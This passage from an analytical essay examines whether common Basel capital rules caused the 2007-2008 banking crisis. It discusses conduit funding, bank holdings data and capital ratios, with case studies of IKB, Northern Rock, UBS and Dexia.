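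This pattern fits the last row of the table better than the others, although O'Brien and Szerszeń tested for clusters of breaches over time at one bank, not breaches at several banks on the same day. An unusually severe shock could also produce many breaches without any fault in the models. To examine this, they estimated alternative VaR figures from the banks' own trading results, using models that give recent volatility more weight. The alternatives had fewer breaches in the crisis and no clusters, so the increase in risk was detectable from the banks' own results, but the banks' models were too slow to reflect it.

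Banks with very different VaR figures can still share an error if their models all respond too slowly to volatility. A model that responds faster also raises required capital faster when prices fall. If every bank had used one in 2007, they would have had fewer VaR breaches but also reason to sell sooner and more abruptly.

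## Statistical studies of what banks held in 2007 and which banks failed

Romano's main claim about the crisis is that the same risk weights favoured mortgages and highly rated mortgage securities in every country, so banks worldwide bought them and a US housing problem became a global banking crisis. This claim concerns what banks owned, since banks can share a faulty way of measuring risk and still own very different assets. Without the common rules, she thinks, US banks might have borne most of the losses. She had already made the general argument in *For Diversity in the International Regulation of Financial Institutions* (2014).

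### Romano's causal claim and her evidence

Romano describes a sequence of events that begins with capital rules and ends with forced sales:

1. Low risk weights led banks in many countries to buy mortgage securities.
2. Banks paid for them with short-term borrowing. Much of it took the form of repos, in which the borrower sells a security and agrees to buy it back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price.
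3. When US house prices fell in 2007 and subprime borrowers defaulted, lenders could not tell which banks held the bad mortgages, so they stopped renewing their loans.
4. Banks that had lost their funding sold similar assets at the same time. Prices fell, and accounting rules made even banks that weren't selling record losses.

For the first step, Romano relies on the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman. He found that banks on average held more mortgage securities than insurers, pension funds, mutual funds or hedge funds, and that banks' holdings were more concentrated in them. She infers that investors without Basel's incentives did not think the securities were worth buying.

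That is a reasonable inference, but banks differ from pension funds in more than their capital rules. Some banks created mortgage securities and held them until they found buyers, and banks could borrow overnight to pay for them. To isolate the effect of the rules, we would need investors who resembled banks in these respects but had no risk weights. The US investment banks come closest. Romano notes that they too bought mortgages, packaged them and held the securities until they could sell them. Two of these banks, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, were outside the Basel system and also failed, but the comparison is imperfect because the SEC's scheme for them borrowed from Basel.

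Romano also points out that the large institutions that failed outside the United States were banks under Basel rules. This is weak evidence, since by 2007 nearly every large bank outside the United States was under Basel rules, including the ones that survived.

Her remaining evidence is about asset-backed commercial paper, the short-term debt that separate vehicles issued with banks' guarantees. Researchers have much better data on this debt. In January 2007 about $1.2 trillion of it was outstanding, and close to half of the sponsors were outside the United States.

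### How the commercial paper vehicles worked

Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, collected rating reports on practically all of these vehicles, which bankers call conduits. A typical conduit worked like this:

1. A bank set up a separate company, the conduit, to buy loans or securities that borrowers would repay over three to five years.
2. The conduit raised the money by selling commercial paper that fell due within about 30 days, mainly to money market funds.
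3. When the paper fell due, the conduit repaid it by selling new paper.
4. The bank promised to repay investors if the conduit could not sell new paper. In return it collected a fee or kept the conduit's profits.

The terms of a bank's guarantee to its conduit determined how much capital the bank needed. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to pay even if the conduit's assets defaulted, so supervisors required as much capital as for assets on the bank's own balance sheet. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to pay only if the assets were not in default, so supervisors treated the guarantee as cover for a temporary shortage of cash and required little or no capital.

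In practice a liquidity guarantee covered almost everything. Banks defined default by measures that move slowly, such as the share of borrowers who were behind on their payments. Investors whose paper fell due within weeks could nearly always get their money back before the assets counted as being in default. For $100 million of business loans, the capital requirements were:

| Where the loans were and what the bank promised | Capital required |
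|---|---|
| On the bank's own balance sheet | $8 million |
| In a conduit, with a credit guarantee | $8 million |
| In a conduit, with a liquidity guarantee, in most countries under Basel I | $0 |
| The same, in the United States from 2004 | $0.8 million |
| The same, under Basel II's standardised approach | $1.6 million |
| The same, in Spain and Portugal | $8 million |

Basel II, which European banks were still adopting in 2007, would have narrowed this gap.

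### Evidence that capital rules encouraged the conduits

The growth of commercial paper followed the changes in US rules fairly closely. In 2001, after the energy company Enron collapsed, US accounting standard-setters began to consider making banks bring conduits onto their balance sheets, and the market stopped growing. In July 2004 US bank regulators made the favourable capital treatment permanent. The paper issued by commercial banks' conduits with liquidity guarantees then grew from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007. This timing is weak evidence that the rules caused the growth, because US mortgage lending was booming in the same years.

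Acharya and colleagues compared 126 large US and European banks between 2000 and 2006 and found that banks with lower leverage ratios sponsored more asset-backed commercial paper with liquidity guarantees. A fall of 2.6 percentage points in the leverage ratio went with an increase in such paper equal to about 10% of the bank's equity, compared with an average of 25%. They found no such link for credit guarantees, which exposed the bank to almost the same risk but saved no capital. Of the $1,236 billion of paper outstanding in January 2007, liquidity guarantees covered 61% and credit guarantees 13%. Banks that only wanted the investments would have had no reason to prefer one kind of guarantee so strongly.

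The last row of the table supports the same conclusion. Spain and Portugal required banks to hold full capital against assets in conduits, and their banks sponsored no conduits.

Conduits also earned very little. Acharya and colleagues estimate revenue of about 0.1% of assets a year, or $100,000 on $100 million. With full capital requirements, the bank would have needed $8 million from shareholders, who might expect a return five percentage points above what lenders charge. That would have cost an extra $400,000 a year, so the conduit would have lost $300,000. The five points are an assumption, and shareholders in a bank with very safe assets might accept less, but the conduit would have broken even only if they accepted 1.25 points or less. The revenue figures come from just two banks, so this calculation is a rough check on the other results.

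Together these findings make a good case that the capital rules caused much of the growth in bank conduits. They also show how widely the exposure had spread by January 2007:

| Sponsor's home country | Sponsors | Commercial paper outstanding |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 67 | $492 billion |
| Germany | 15 | $204 billion |
| United Kingdom | 10 | $196 billion |
| Other countries | 35 | $345 billion |

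Romano's "close to half" refers to the number of sponsors and understates her case, because sponsors outside the United States accounted for 60% of the paper. European banks sponsored the ten largest bank conduits, at least five of which held mainly US assets. The Dutch bank ABN Amro had $31 billion of Tier 1 capital and backed $69 billion of paper.

The run began on 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value their US mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate on conduits' overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the Federal Reserve's target rate. By December the market for conduits' paper had shrunk from $1.3 trillion to $833 billion. Banks had to take over the funding and bear the losses. Acharya and colleagues had no data on the losses, but if the assets lost 5–15% of their value, sponsors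 lost $68–204 billion and outside investors only about $2–5 billion.

Among 88 banks, the share price of a bank whose conduits were as large as its equity fell 1.1 percentage points more in the three days around 9 August 2007 than that of a bank with no conduits. There was no such difference from January to July, so banks with conduits had not simply been doing worse all year.

The conduits are better evidence for Romano's argument than the US rule on highly rated mortgage securities, because the zero charge on short-term promises applied in most countries under Basel I. But the zero charge did not favour mortgages, since a bank saved just as much capital by putting customers' unpaid bills in a conduit. Conduits that mainly held such receivables had issued $437 billion of paper, compared with $387 billion from conduits that mainly held asset-backed securities. The common rule gave banks in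 many countries the same dependence on 30-day funding, whatever assets they had bought with it.

### IKB

The US housing market hurt IKB, a medium-sized bank in Düsseldorf, even though the bank's main business was long-term lending to German companies. IKB had about a tenth of the market for such loans to medium-sized manufacturers, but competition was strong and margins were low. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 21 October 2008 on State aid measure C 10/08* (2009), IKB began to invest in international loan portfolios at the beginning of the century to spread its risks across regions and industries and to earn commission. Moving the risks into off-balance-sheet vehicles also freed capital for more lending.

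IKB's largest vehicle, Rhineland Funding, had $16.7 billion of commercial paper outstanding at the start of 2007. Nearly all its assets were collateralised debt obligations and similar securities, which repackage loans or tranches of other securitisations. Most were American and had AAA ratings. IKB had promised Rhineland €8.1 billion through liquidity guarantees and was exposed to another €1.2 billion through a related structure called Havenrock. Neither amount appeared on IKB's balance sheet, which showed total assets of €49.1 billion at the end of 2006.

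On 27 July 2007 another German bank told the banking supervisor, BaFin, that it was withdrawing its credit line to IKB. BaFin warned that it would close IKB unless others took over the Rhineland risks. Two days later KfW, a state-owned development bank that held 38% of IKB, agreed to take them on with help from Germany's banking associations. The rescue came eleven days before BNP Paribas froze its funds. The New Bagehot Project's *Ad Hoc Capital Injections* reports that the US inquiry into the crisis called IKB the "first big casualty" of the commercial paper run.

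Germany at first expected the rescue of IKB to cost €3.5 billion. By August 2008, realised and expected losses on IKB's portfolio investments had reached about €10.3 billion. The investments totalled €18.3 billion and had produced an operating profit of only €11.3 million in the bank's last financial year before the crisis.

Full capital requirements would not have covered such losses, because 8% of €18.3 billion of investments is less than €1.5 billion. A stricter rule could have saved IKB only by making the investments unattractive. Judging by Acharya and colleagues' figures for conduits, it probably would have done so. IKB is also an example of the danger that Wagner described in his work on diversification. By spreading its risks beyond German companies, IKB acquired the same exposure to US mortgages as much larger banks in London, Amsterdam and New York.

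### What 231 American banks held

Erel, Nadauld and Stulz (2012), in *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much*, found that most American banks owned almost no mortgage securities. If low risk weights had driven banks into these securities, most banks subject to those weights should have owned many of them.

US banks did not report these holdings separately before the crisis, so Erel and colleagues estimated them from capital reports. They took each bank's securities with risk weights of 20% or 50% and subtracted those issued by the government and the government-sponsored mortgage agencies. The remainder was privately issued tranches rated A or better. They then added privately issued mortgage securities from trading books and, in their broadest measure, collateralised debt obligations and everything in the banks' conduits. Including the conduits overstates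 the holdings, because they held other assets too. The sample was 231 listed banks with assets of at least $1 billion at the end of 2006.

| Banks | Highly rated tranches as a share of total assets, broadest measure |
|---|---|
| Median bank | Under 0.2% |
| Average of all 231 banks | 1.5% |
| Average of the banks with large trading books | 6.6% |
| JPMorgan Chase | 4.3% |
| Bank of America | 5.1% |
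| Citigroup | 10.7% |

A typical bank could have lost its entire holding of these tranches without serious harm, but a loss of about 60% on them would have wiped out Citigroup's common equity, which was 6.3% of its assets.

Friedman compared averages when he found that banks held more than other investors. In these figures, the average for banks is many times the median because a few banks held so much. His finding may therefore be true of the banking industry as a whole but not of most banks.

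Erel and colleagues found that the best predictor of a bank's holdings of highly rated tranches was its own securitisation business. The 49 banks that had securitised loans in the previous few years held about 1.5 percentage points more of their assets in these tranches than similar banks that had not. They may have had unsold tranches, known the product better, or kept some to reassure buyers, but the data could not separate these explanations. The link did not extend to mortgage securities from the government-sponsored agencies, so a general preference for mortgages does not explain it.

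Several tests for a response to capital rules found nothing:

- Banks whose leverage had risen most around the US rule change of 2001 did not hold significantly more tranches in 2006.
- Banks with less capital relative to their assets did not hold more either.
- Banks that used VaR models for their trading books held no more than other banks of similar size.
- Securitising banks had more risk-weighted assets for their size than other large banks, when a bank that was securitising to save capital should have had fewer.

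Conduits were the exception, and Erel and colleagues accept that banks used them to take advantage of lower capital requirements. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Acharya and colleagues. Banks that sponsored conduits held no more tranches on their own balance sheets than other banks did, so the conduits' assets were in addition to those holdings. Researchers find a response to the rules in the conduits, where an AAA tranche needed almost no capital, rather than on the balance sheet, where it needed $1.60 per $100.

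### How far this undercuts Romano

The American figures rule out the simplest version of Romano's claim, that a common risk weight makes banks alike. All 231 banks had the same weights, but their holdings ranged from almost nothing to a tenth of their assets, so something other than the weights must explain the differences.

A narrower version of the argument is still consistent with the evidence. The three largest banks held half of the sample's tranches and half of its assets, and trouble at a few banks of that size can start a crisis regardless of what the other 228 own. Low weights could also have mattered mainly to banks that were already equipped to use them. Erel and colleagues allow for this possibility. If the banks that securitised were also those for which saving capital was most valuable, a response to the rules would look the same in the data as a link between securitisation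 and tranche holdings.

The securitisation business is also hard to treat as a rival explanation because capital rules were one of the reasons banks went into it. If the rules led a bank to open a securitisation desk, and the desk accumulated tranches, a statistical test comparing banks with the same amount of securitisation would attribute the holdings to the desk and find no role for the rules.

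The changes over time don't settle the matter either. The banks' total on-balance-sheet holdings grew from $64 billion in 2002 to $228 billion in 2006, but the average bank's holdings hardly changed as a share of its assets. The records start in 2002, just after the 20% weight took effect, so they include no holdings under the old rule for comparison.

The study covers only American commercial banks, but Romano's claim is global. For European banks, the best evidence still comes from conduits. Exposure to conduits was also concentrated, and the median bank in Acharya and colleagues' sample of large US and European banks had none.

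### Which capital ratio picked out the weak banks

Erel and colleagues also found that, after adjusting for size and a few other characteristics, banks with many tranches had looked no riskier beforehand than other banks on any of the usual measures, including leverage and the volatility of profits. Yet between July 2007 and December 2008, the shares of the fifth of banks with the largest holdings did about 14 percentage points worse than those of the fifth with the smallest. The capital ratios that supervisors watched should have helped predict such trouble, and researchers have tested which ratio predicted it best.

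The two ratios can give opposite impressions of the same banks:

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | $100 million | $100 million |
| Risk-weighted assets | $75 million | $40 million |
| Capital | $6 million | $3.2 million |
| Risk-weighted capital ratio | 8% | 8% |
| Leverage ratio | 6% | 3.2% |
| Capital after a 4% loss on all assets | $2 million | −$0.8 million |

The risk-weighted ratio is the better guide if Bank B's assets really are about half as risky as Bank A's, because Bank B will then lose less than 4% when Bank A loses 4%. If the weights are wrong, the leverage ratio is the better guide. Comparing the two ratios therefore partly tests the weights.

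In *The dog and the frisbee*, a speech at a Federal Reserve conference, Haldane and Madouros (2012) tested whether the capital ratios of about 100 of the world's largest banks at the end of 2006 predicted which ones later failed. Leverage ratios helped to distinguish the banks that failed from those that survived, but risk-weighted ratios did not to a statistically significant degree. Haldane and Madouros, both at the Bank of England, used the result to argue for simpler regulation. Aikman and colleagues (2021) likewise found that simple indicators such as leverage often predicted failure better than complex ones across large banks in several countries. Few large banks closed, so researchers have to decide which rescues to count as failures, and the number of cases is small enough that a handful of these decisions can change the result.

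Share prices avoid that problem because every listed bank has one. In *Bank Capital* (2013), Asli Demirgüç-Kunt, Enrica Detragiache and Ouarda Merrouche followed banks in multiple countries before and during the crisis. Capital made little difference to share returns before the crisis. During the crisis, the shares of better-capitalised banks held up better, and the link was stronger when capital was measured by the leverage ratio rather than the risk-weighted ratio, especially among large banks.

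Andrea Beltratti and René Stulz's *The Credit Crisis Around the Globe* (2012) compared the returns of large banks worldwide from July 2007 to December 2008. Banks with less leverage did better, as did those whose shares had risen less before the crisis. Levinson mentions similar findings as a reason to doubt that investors discipline risky banks. The paper also found that differences between countries' banking regulations were mostly unrelated to performance, except that large banks did better where the law restricted their activities more. This weakens the case for blaming regulation, although countries' capital rules differed too little to make the comparison informative on capital.

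The leverage ratio is not always the better predictor. Yang's *Predicting bank failures* covers 417 failures between 2008 and 2012. The leverage ratio better predicted the failure of large banks, but both ratios were important for smaller ones. In the American sample of 231 banks, Erel and colleagues found that total assets relative to Tier 1 capital, roughly the inverse of the leverage ratio, did not help to explain share returns in the crisis once they controlled for other characteristics. In an older study of US banks in the early 1990s, Arturo Estrella, Sangkyun Park and Stavros Peristiani found the two ratios about equally good at predicting failure.

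The risk-weighted ratio seems to have failed mainly at large banks in this crisis. Two explanations fit the pattern. The first is that simple measures work better where data are scarce and extreme losses are common, as Aikman and colleagues found in simulations. Those conditions hold for the world's largest banks. The second is that large banks had more ways to reduce their risk-weighted assets. In Acharya and colleagues' sample, the average bank had $1.80 of total assets for each dollar of risk-weighted assets in 2000 and $2.20 in 2006, which means the average risk weight fell from about 56% to 45%. Banks also differed much less in their risk-weighted ratios than in their leverage ratios, as one would expect if they all managed the ratio that supervisors were watching. When every bank steers towards the same ratio, supervisors can't learn much from it about which banks are weak.

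The same problem arose with government bonds in the euro area's debt crisis, which began in 2009. These bonds had a risk weight of zero, so a bank with large holdings of Greek bonds still had a good risk-weighted ratio. Acharya and colleagues point out that the danger was visible only in the leverage ratio. Romano sees the zero weight as another case of common rules leading banks into one asset. Banks also bought government bonds for other reasons, including the need for securities they could sell quickly.

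The leverage ratio may have predicted trouble well in 2007 partly because so few banks outside the United States had to meet one, so it might have worked less well if every country had enforced it. US banks did have to meet one, and they found a way round it. Accounting rules let a bank leave a conduit off its balance sheet if it sold the conduit's "expected loss" to someone else. Because past defaults had been rare, the expected loss came to about 0.1% of the assets. The bank sold a note for that amount and kept nearly all of the risk of a severe loss. Citigroup restructured two conduits with $93 billion of paper this way and left less than $1 billion of conduit assets on its balance sheet.

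Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, defend using both the risk-weighted ratio and the leverage ratio because each addresses a different weakness. The evidence from the crisis supports this more than abolishing risk weights, since a leverage ratio alone would still give banks a reason to prefer risky loans.

### The missing comparison group

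Statistical studies can compare banks under the Basel rules with one another, but Romano's claim is about what banks would have held without those rules. Every country with large international banks had adopted Basel I, so there were no similar countries outside the system for comparison.

The American figures show why this matters. In 2006 securitising banks held 3.1% of their assets in highly rated tranches and other banks held 0.8%. The last two rows below are invented, and both are consistent with those figures:

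| | Securitising banks | Other banks |
|---|---|---|
| Actual holdings in 2006 | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| Holdings without low risk weights, if the weights caused most of the purchases | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Holdings without low risk weights, if the weights had no effect | 3.1% | 0.8% |

Researchers can observe only the top row. With more banks or better statistics, they could measure it more precisely, but they still couldn't tell which of the other rows is right.

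Spain and Portugal come closest to a comparison group because they used a different rule for conduits, but they are only two countries, and they kept the rest of the Basel rules. Their example also counts against part of Romano's argument, because the common standard did not prevent them from requiring more capital, and they avoided the conduits without leaving the accord.

Romano concedes that US regulators could likewise have raised the requirements for subprime mortgages on their own. They had little wish to, because both main parties supported wider home ownership and regulators saw subprime loans as a way to reach people whom banks had long refused. Nonbank lenders, which had no Basel requirements, made many of the mortgages. The regulators also misjudged the danger. In May 2007 Ben Bernanke, the Federal Reserve chairman, said he did not expect significant spillovers from subprime mortgages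 to the rest of the economy. Many economists and investors made the same mistake, including people who had no reason to use a Basel formula.

Credit ratings and risk weights encouraged investors to buy the same securities at the same time, so a study of who bought those securities cannot easily separate their effects. Under rules unrelated to bank capital, the money market funds that bought most of the commercial paper could hold only highly rated securities. If AAA ratings had been accurate, the 20% risk weight would have done little harm.

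The strongest objection to Romano's claim that the crisis could have stayed local is that banks relied on short-term funding. Levinson notes that some banks that seemed well placed in 2007 ran out of cash rather than capital, and that strong rules on cash reserves hardly existed because Basel II did not require them. By Romano's own account, the panic also spread to securities backed by car loans and credit card debts, although those borrowers were not defaulting in the same way. Banks stopped lending to one another because they did not know which banks had losses. A bank that owned no American mortgages but borrowed from other banks every night would have been in trouble too. Different risk weights in each country might have reduced the losses abroad, but lenders still would not have known which banks were safe.

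## Case reports from Northern Rock, UBS, Dexia and Canada

Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, owned hardly any American mortgages, but it needed a rescue within five weeks of the panic of August 2007. UBS, the largest Swiss bank, lost tens of billions of dollars on mortgage securities that its risk reports had shown as carrying almost no risk. Statistics on holdings and share prices can't show what managers and supervisors believed at the time, but official investigators could question them and read the banks' internal papers. Their reports can help trace the steps from a capital rule to a failure.

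### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a mutual building society until 1997, when it became a bank. Its assets then grew by about 23% a year, from £15.8 billion to more than £100 billion by the end of 2006. The economist Marco Onado, in *The Failure of Northern Rock* (edited by Bruni and Llewellyn, 2009), reports that retail deposits supplied only 23% of the bank's funds just before the crisis. Most of the rest came from selling mortgage-backed securities and borrowing in financial markets.

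On 29 June 2007 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's bank supervisor, approved the bank's use of Basel II's IRB approach. Blundell-Wignall and Atkinson (2008), in *The Sub-prime Crisis*, give the bank's risk-weighted assets under both accords, from which the other figures follow:

| Northern Rock, June 2007 | Basel I | Basel II |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | £113 billion | £113 billion |
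| Risk-weighted assets | £34 billion | £19 billion |
| Capital required at 8% | £2.7 billion | £1.5 billion |
| Tier 1 capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | About 6% | 11.3% |
| Tier 1 capital as a share of total assets | About 2% | About 2% |

Mortgages made up three quarters of Northern Rock's assets and carried a 50% risk weight under Basel I. The bank's total risk-weighted assets fell by 44%, so the average weight on its mortgages dropped to 28% or less, unless the weights on its other assets fell by more than 44%.

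*Northern Rock interesting angle* (2007), an anonymous blog post, quotes the bank's interim results of 25 July, in which the directors said the benefits of Basel II enabled them to raise the dividend by 30%. They also planned to buy back shares, according to The Irish Times' *Northern Rock ups dividend 30%*. The chief executive, Adam Applegarth, later told members of parliament that the bank had spent two and a half years preparing for Basel II and then found, in consultation with the FSA, that it had surplus capital to return to shareholders.

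Much of that surplus was not yet available. If the FSA applied the Basel Committee's transitional floor, the requirement could fall by only 5% in 2007, or about £0.14 billion. Northern Rock also cancelled the dividend after the run, so the payment did not weaken the bank.

Northern Rock's real problem was refinancing. *Reflections on Modern Bank Runs* dates its demise to 9 August, when short-term funding markets almost froze, five weeks before any depositor queued. According to Onado, the bank's repayments due within three months exceeded the money it could expect to receive by more than £25 billion. The bank had bought some insurance against losing access to funding, but Applegarth thought its funding sources were varied enough that it didn't need much.

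At 8.30 on the evening of Thursday 13 September, the BBC reported that Northern Rock had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. Long queues formed outside branches the next day, and the bank's website collapsed, according to the *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report*, the UK parliament's inquiry into the run. British deposit insurance then covered the first £2,000 in full and 90% of the next £33,000, so a customer with £20,000 would lose £1,800 if the bank failed and had good reason to queue. Depositors withdrew about £3 billion in three days, according to Bruni and Llewellyn's volume, while UK Parliament's *Report looks at nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) gives a total of £4.6 billion. The run stopped after the government guaranteed deposits.

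Even without the transitional floor, Basel II would have freed only £1.2 billion, a small amount compared with the £25 billion funding gap. The accord set no minimum for a bank's cash or for how long its funding must last, and Onado points out that Northern Rock's funding strategy complied fully with the rules. The Treasury Committee called the directors the "principal authors" of the bank's troubles because they had relied so heavily on wholesale funding, and it also criticised the FSA.

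Capital still mattered, because lenders knew that a 2% fall in the value of Northern Rock's assets would wipe out its shareholders' equity. More capital might have persuaded some lenders to keep lending. But the bank's capital was about 2% of its assets under either accord, and the bank met the minimum requirement under both.

Blundell-Wignall and Atkinson think Basel II did its damage earlier, when banks expanded their mortgage business because they expected lower risk weights. In a 2004 trial calculation, American banks' minimum capital for home mortgages fell by an average of 61.5%. A senior investment banker told them anonymously that his bank had begun planning around Basel II as soon as the Committee published it. This is useful evidence of intent at one bank. Northern Rock is a less convincing example, because it had been growing rapidly since 1997, two years before the Committee first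 outlined the new accord. Its assets rose by 28% in the year to June 2007, only somewhat faster than its earlier average.

Blundell-Wignall and Atkinson also estimate that this anticipation accounted for about $0.5 trillion of the $2 trillion of privately issued US mortgage securities outstanding in February 2008. They attribute another $0.8 trillion to limits that a US regulator had placed on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage agencies, which left a gap for private issuers. To get the first figure, they assumed that banks began acting on the new weights at the start of 2005. Their estimate for Basel II would therefore probably include part of the effect of anything else that fed the American boom from that date, such as looser lending standards.

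Northern Rock is mainly a case of shared exposure, because it relied on the same source of funding as other banks. Onado reports that at the end of 2007 loans were well above 100% of deposits at most British, Spanish and German banks, and above 150% at some. The accord did not create this dependence on funding other than deposits, but it did not require banks to hold extra capital for it.

The same essay reports that in the six years before the crisis, British, Swiss and German banks increased their leverage significantly while French, Spanish and Italian banks generally reduced theirs. All were under the same accord, so this difference is hard to explain if the common rule was to blame. Basel allowed supervisors to demand more capital from banks with risky business models. Onado thinks the FSA did not do so because it valued its reputation for light regulation, which attracted financial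 business to London. He concludes that Europe needed more uniform regulation, the opposite of Romano's remedy.

### UBS

UBS reported to its shareholders in April 2008 on how it had lost so much money. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirmed UBS's conclusions after a separate investigation. The largest losses came from collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), the kind of repackaged securities that IKB's vehicle had held. UBS assembled CDOs, mostly from riskier mortgage tranches, and sold slices of them to investors. The safest slice, which bankers call super senior, ranked above the other AAA slices and paid so little interest that few investors wanted it. UBS at first sold these super senior slices, then began to keep them and buy more from other banks. It had about $50 billion of them when the crisis began.

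Several decisions combined to make these positions almost disappear from its risk figures:

1. Risk managers relied on the AAA rating and did not examine the mortgages underneath. The VaR model therefore treated a super senior slice much like any other AAA security, with a history of very small price changes.
2. On many positions UBS bought protection against only the first 2–4% of losses. Its statistical analysis of past prices suggested that this would be enough even in a severe downturn.
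3. UBS then regarded the positions as "VaR neutral" and left them out of key risk reports, which showed holdings only after subtracting hedges.
4. Most business lines had no limit on the face value of such positions, so nothing else alerted senior managers to their size.

Suppose UBS held $100 million of a super senior slice with protection against the first 3% of losses. If the worst plausible loss in the model was 2%, the position would add nothing to VaR, and neither would a hundred more like it. If the slices then lost 40% of their value, UBS would lose $37 million on each.

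A AAA rating on a CDO also meant something different from a AAA rating on a government bond. A CDO might consist of BBB tranches from many mortgage pools. Each tranche starts to lose money when its pool has lost 9% and is worthless when the pool has lost 12%. The super senior slice is the top 60% of the CDO, so the other 40% absorbs losses first.

| Loss on every mortgage pool | Loss on the BBB tranches | Loss on the super senior slice |
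|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 33% | 0% |
| 11% | 67% | 44% |
| 12% | 100% | 100% |

The slice goes from perfectly safe to worthless as mortgage losses rise by two percentage points. Its rating is justified if different pools do badly at different times, because few of the BBB tranches then fail together. That protection disappears when house prices fall across the country. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission notes that the rating agencies had not taken this sensitivity into account either.

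UBS wrote down $21.7 billion on super senior slices, or 43% of the $50 billion. Its write-downs up to mid-2008 totaled about $42.8 billion. The rest came from other trading in mortgage and consumer-loan securities, including at Dillon Read Capital Management, an investment business UBS had set up for wealthy clients.

The Commission found that UBS needed little regulatory capital for its trading positions because of their ratings, "in line with international practice". For $50 billion of these positions, a 20% risk weight would have required $0.8 billion of capital, compared with $4 billion at a 100% weight. As with IKB, even the full charge would not have covered the loss, but it would probably have made such a low-yielding business unattractive.

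UBS provides the clearest evidence of shared error in the four cases. The Commission writes that virtually all other market participants made the same mistakes, and names Merrill Lynch and Citigroup among the firms that kept super senior slices. Blundell-Wignall and Atkinson quote a spring 2007 report in which the International Monetary Fund drew comfort from investment banks' own stress tests. Under those tests, most investors in subprime securitisations would lose nothing even if house prices nationwide fell by more than they ever had. Banks and official bodies were thus reassuring one another with results based on similar data.

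The error also made a shared reaction more likely. UBS's traders believed they could sell the $50 billion quickly if they had to. As a safety reserve, another unit had put spare cash into AAA securities that it expected to sell within a month, and UBS lost $1.99 billion on them. Each bank could reasonably expect to find a buyer as long as the others didn't need to sell.

Even so, UBS lost far more than most competitors that used VaR under the same rules. Its investment bank ranked ninth in fixed-income revenue, and outside consultants had advised it to expand in mortgage securities. The group's treasury lent to its traders at below-market rates, whatever they bought. The Commission stated that no one could have foreseen what the crisis would mean in practice. That is hard to accept, because some competitors had started to cut their mortgage exposure in the third quarter of 2006. UBS's own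 analysts published warnings about subprime loans in 2007, though they did not expect AAA securities to suffer.

A common capital rule therefore required little capital against UBS's mistaken position, but the bank's managers decided how large to make that position. They also chose to use VaR for their own decisions. *UBS report lists failures in risk management* says that UBS described this reliance as "inappropriate" in its own report.

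UBS had not treated the size of its balance sheet as a measure of risk, and it introduced firm limits only in mid-2007. Its Tier 1 capital was 1.44% of its total assets, compared with an average of 5.88% for ten American banks in Blundell-Wignall and Atkinson's sample. Part of that gap comes from accounting rules that make European banks report more of their derivatives as assets. In late 2008, the Swiss authorities imposed a leverage ratio on UBS and Credit Suisse.

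### Dexia and the stress test of July 2011

Dexia, a Franco-Belgian bank that lent mainly to local governments, had needed €6.4 billion of new capital from governments and shareholders in September 2008. On 15 July 2011 it passed a stress test of 90 European banks, which the EBA coordinated. Banks passed if their core Tier 1 capital, the strictest measure then in use, stayed at or above 5% of risk-weighted assets through a hypothetical recession. Dexia's result was 10.4%. Eight banks fell short, by a total of €2.5 billion. In October Belgium agreed to buy Dexia's Belgian retail bank for €4 billion, and Belgium, France and Luxembourg promised to guarantee up to €90 billion of the rest of the group's borrowing.

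Government bonds were one reason for Dexia's high capital ratio. Basel II replaced Basel I's zero risk weight for OECD governments with weights linked to credit ratings, but let national supervisors set a lower weight for their own government's debt in its own currency. EU law extended this treatment to the debt of every member state, so a Belgian bank needed no more capital for a Greek bond in euros than for a Belgian one. Banks on the IRB approach could keep using the zero weight for governments. Later attempts to change the zero weight have not succeeded.

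At the end of 2010, Dexia had about €567 billion of assets but only €141 billion of risk-weighted assets. Its €17 billion of core Tier 1 capital was therefore 12% of its risk-weighted assets but 3% of its total assets.

The stress test marked down only the government bonds in banks' trading books. Banks held most of their government bonds outside those books as long-term holdings, for which they only had to set aside provisions based on credit ratings. No government defaulted in the scenario. Eight months later, Greece's private creditors accepted a cut of more than half in the face value of their bonds and lost about three quarters of the bonds' economic value.

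A harsher assumption about Greece would not have exposed Dexia's weakness, because the bank held only about €3.5 billion of Greek government bonds. A 75% loss on them would have cost €2.6 billion and lowered its test result by about two percentage points, leaving it still well above 5%.

Dexia failed because it had financed long-term loans and bonds with short-term borrowing. It still depended on about €96 billion of short-term funding in mid-2011. As interest rates fell, it also had to hand over large amounts of collateral on the contracts that protected it against rate changes. Lenders withdrew when they began to doubt the bonds of several euro-area governments, including Italy's, which Dexia held in much larger amounts than Greece's. The test measured capital after a recession and did not assess whether a bank could survive losing its lenders.

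Research on other European banks gives better evidence about the zero risk weight on government bonds. Suppose a bank borrows €100 million at 1.5% and buys government bonds that pay 5%. It earns €3.5 million a year and needs no capital for the bonds, while a business loan of the same size and return would require €8 million of capital. The rule gave German bonds the same zero weight as those of every other euro-area government, and the weakest governments paid the most interest.

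Viral Acharya and Sascha Steffen (2015), in *The "Greatest" Carry Trade Ever?*, found that euro-area banks' share prices moved as if the banks had bought the bonds of Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain with money borrowed at rates close to Germany's. The pattern was stronger at large banks and at those with low Tier 1 ratios. The link to low Tier 1 ratios supports the view that the zero risk weight encouraged the purchases, because banks short of capital gain most from assets that require none. It also fits a simpler explanation, that the owners of weak banks had little to lose by taking risks.

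Governments gave banks another reason to buy their bonds. Steven Ongena, Alexander Popov and Neeltje Van Horen (2019), in *The Invisible Hand of the Government*, found that in the weaker countries domestic banks were more likely than foreign ones to increase their holdings of the government's bonds in months when the government had a lot of debt to refinance. The risk weight was the same for both groups, so it can't explain that difference, but pressure from the government can.

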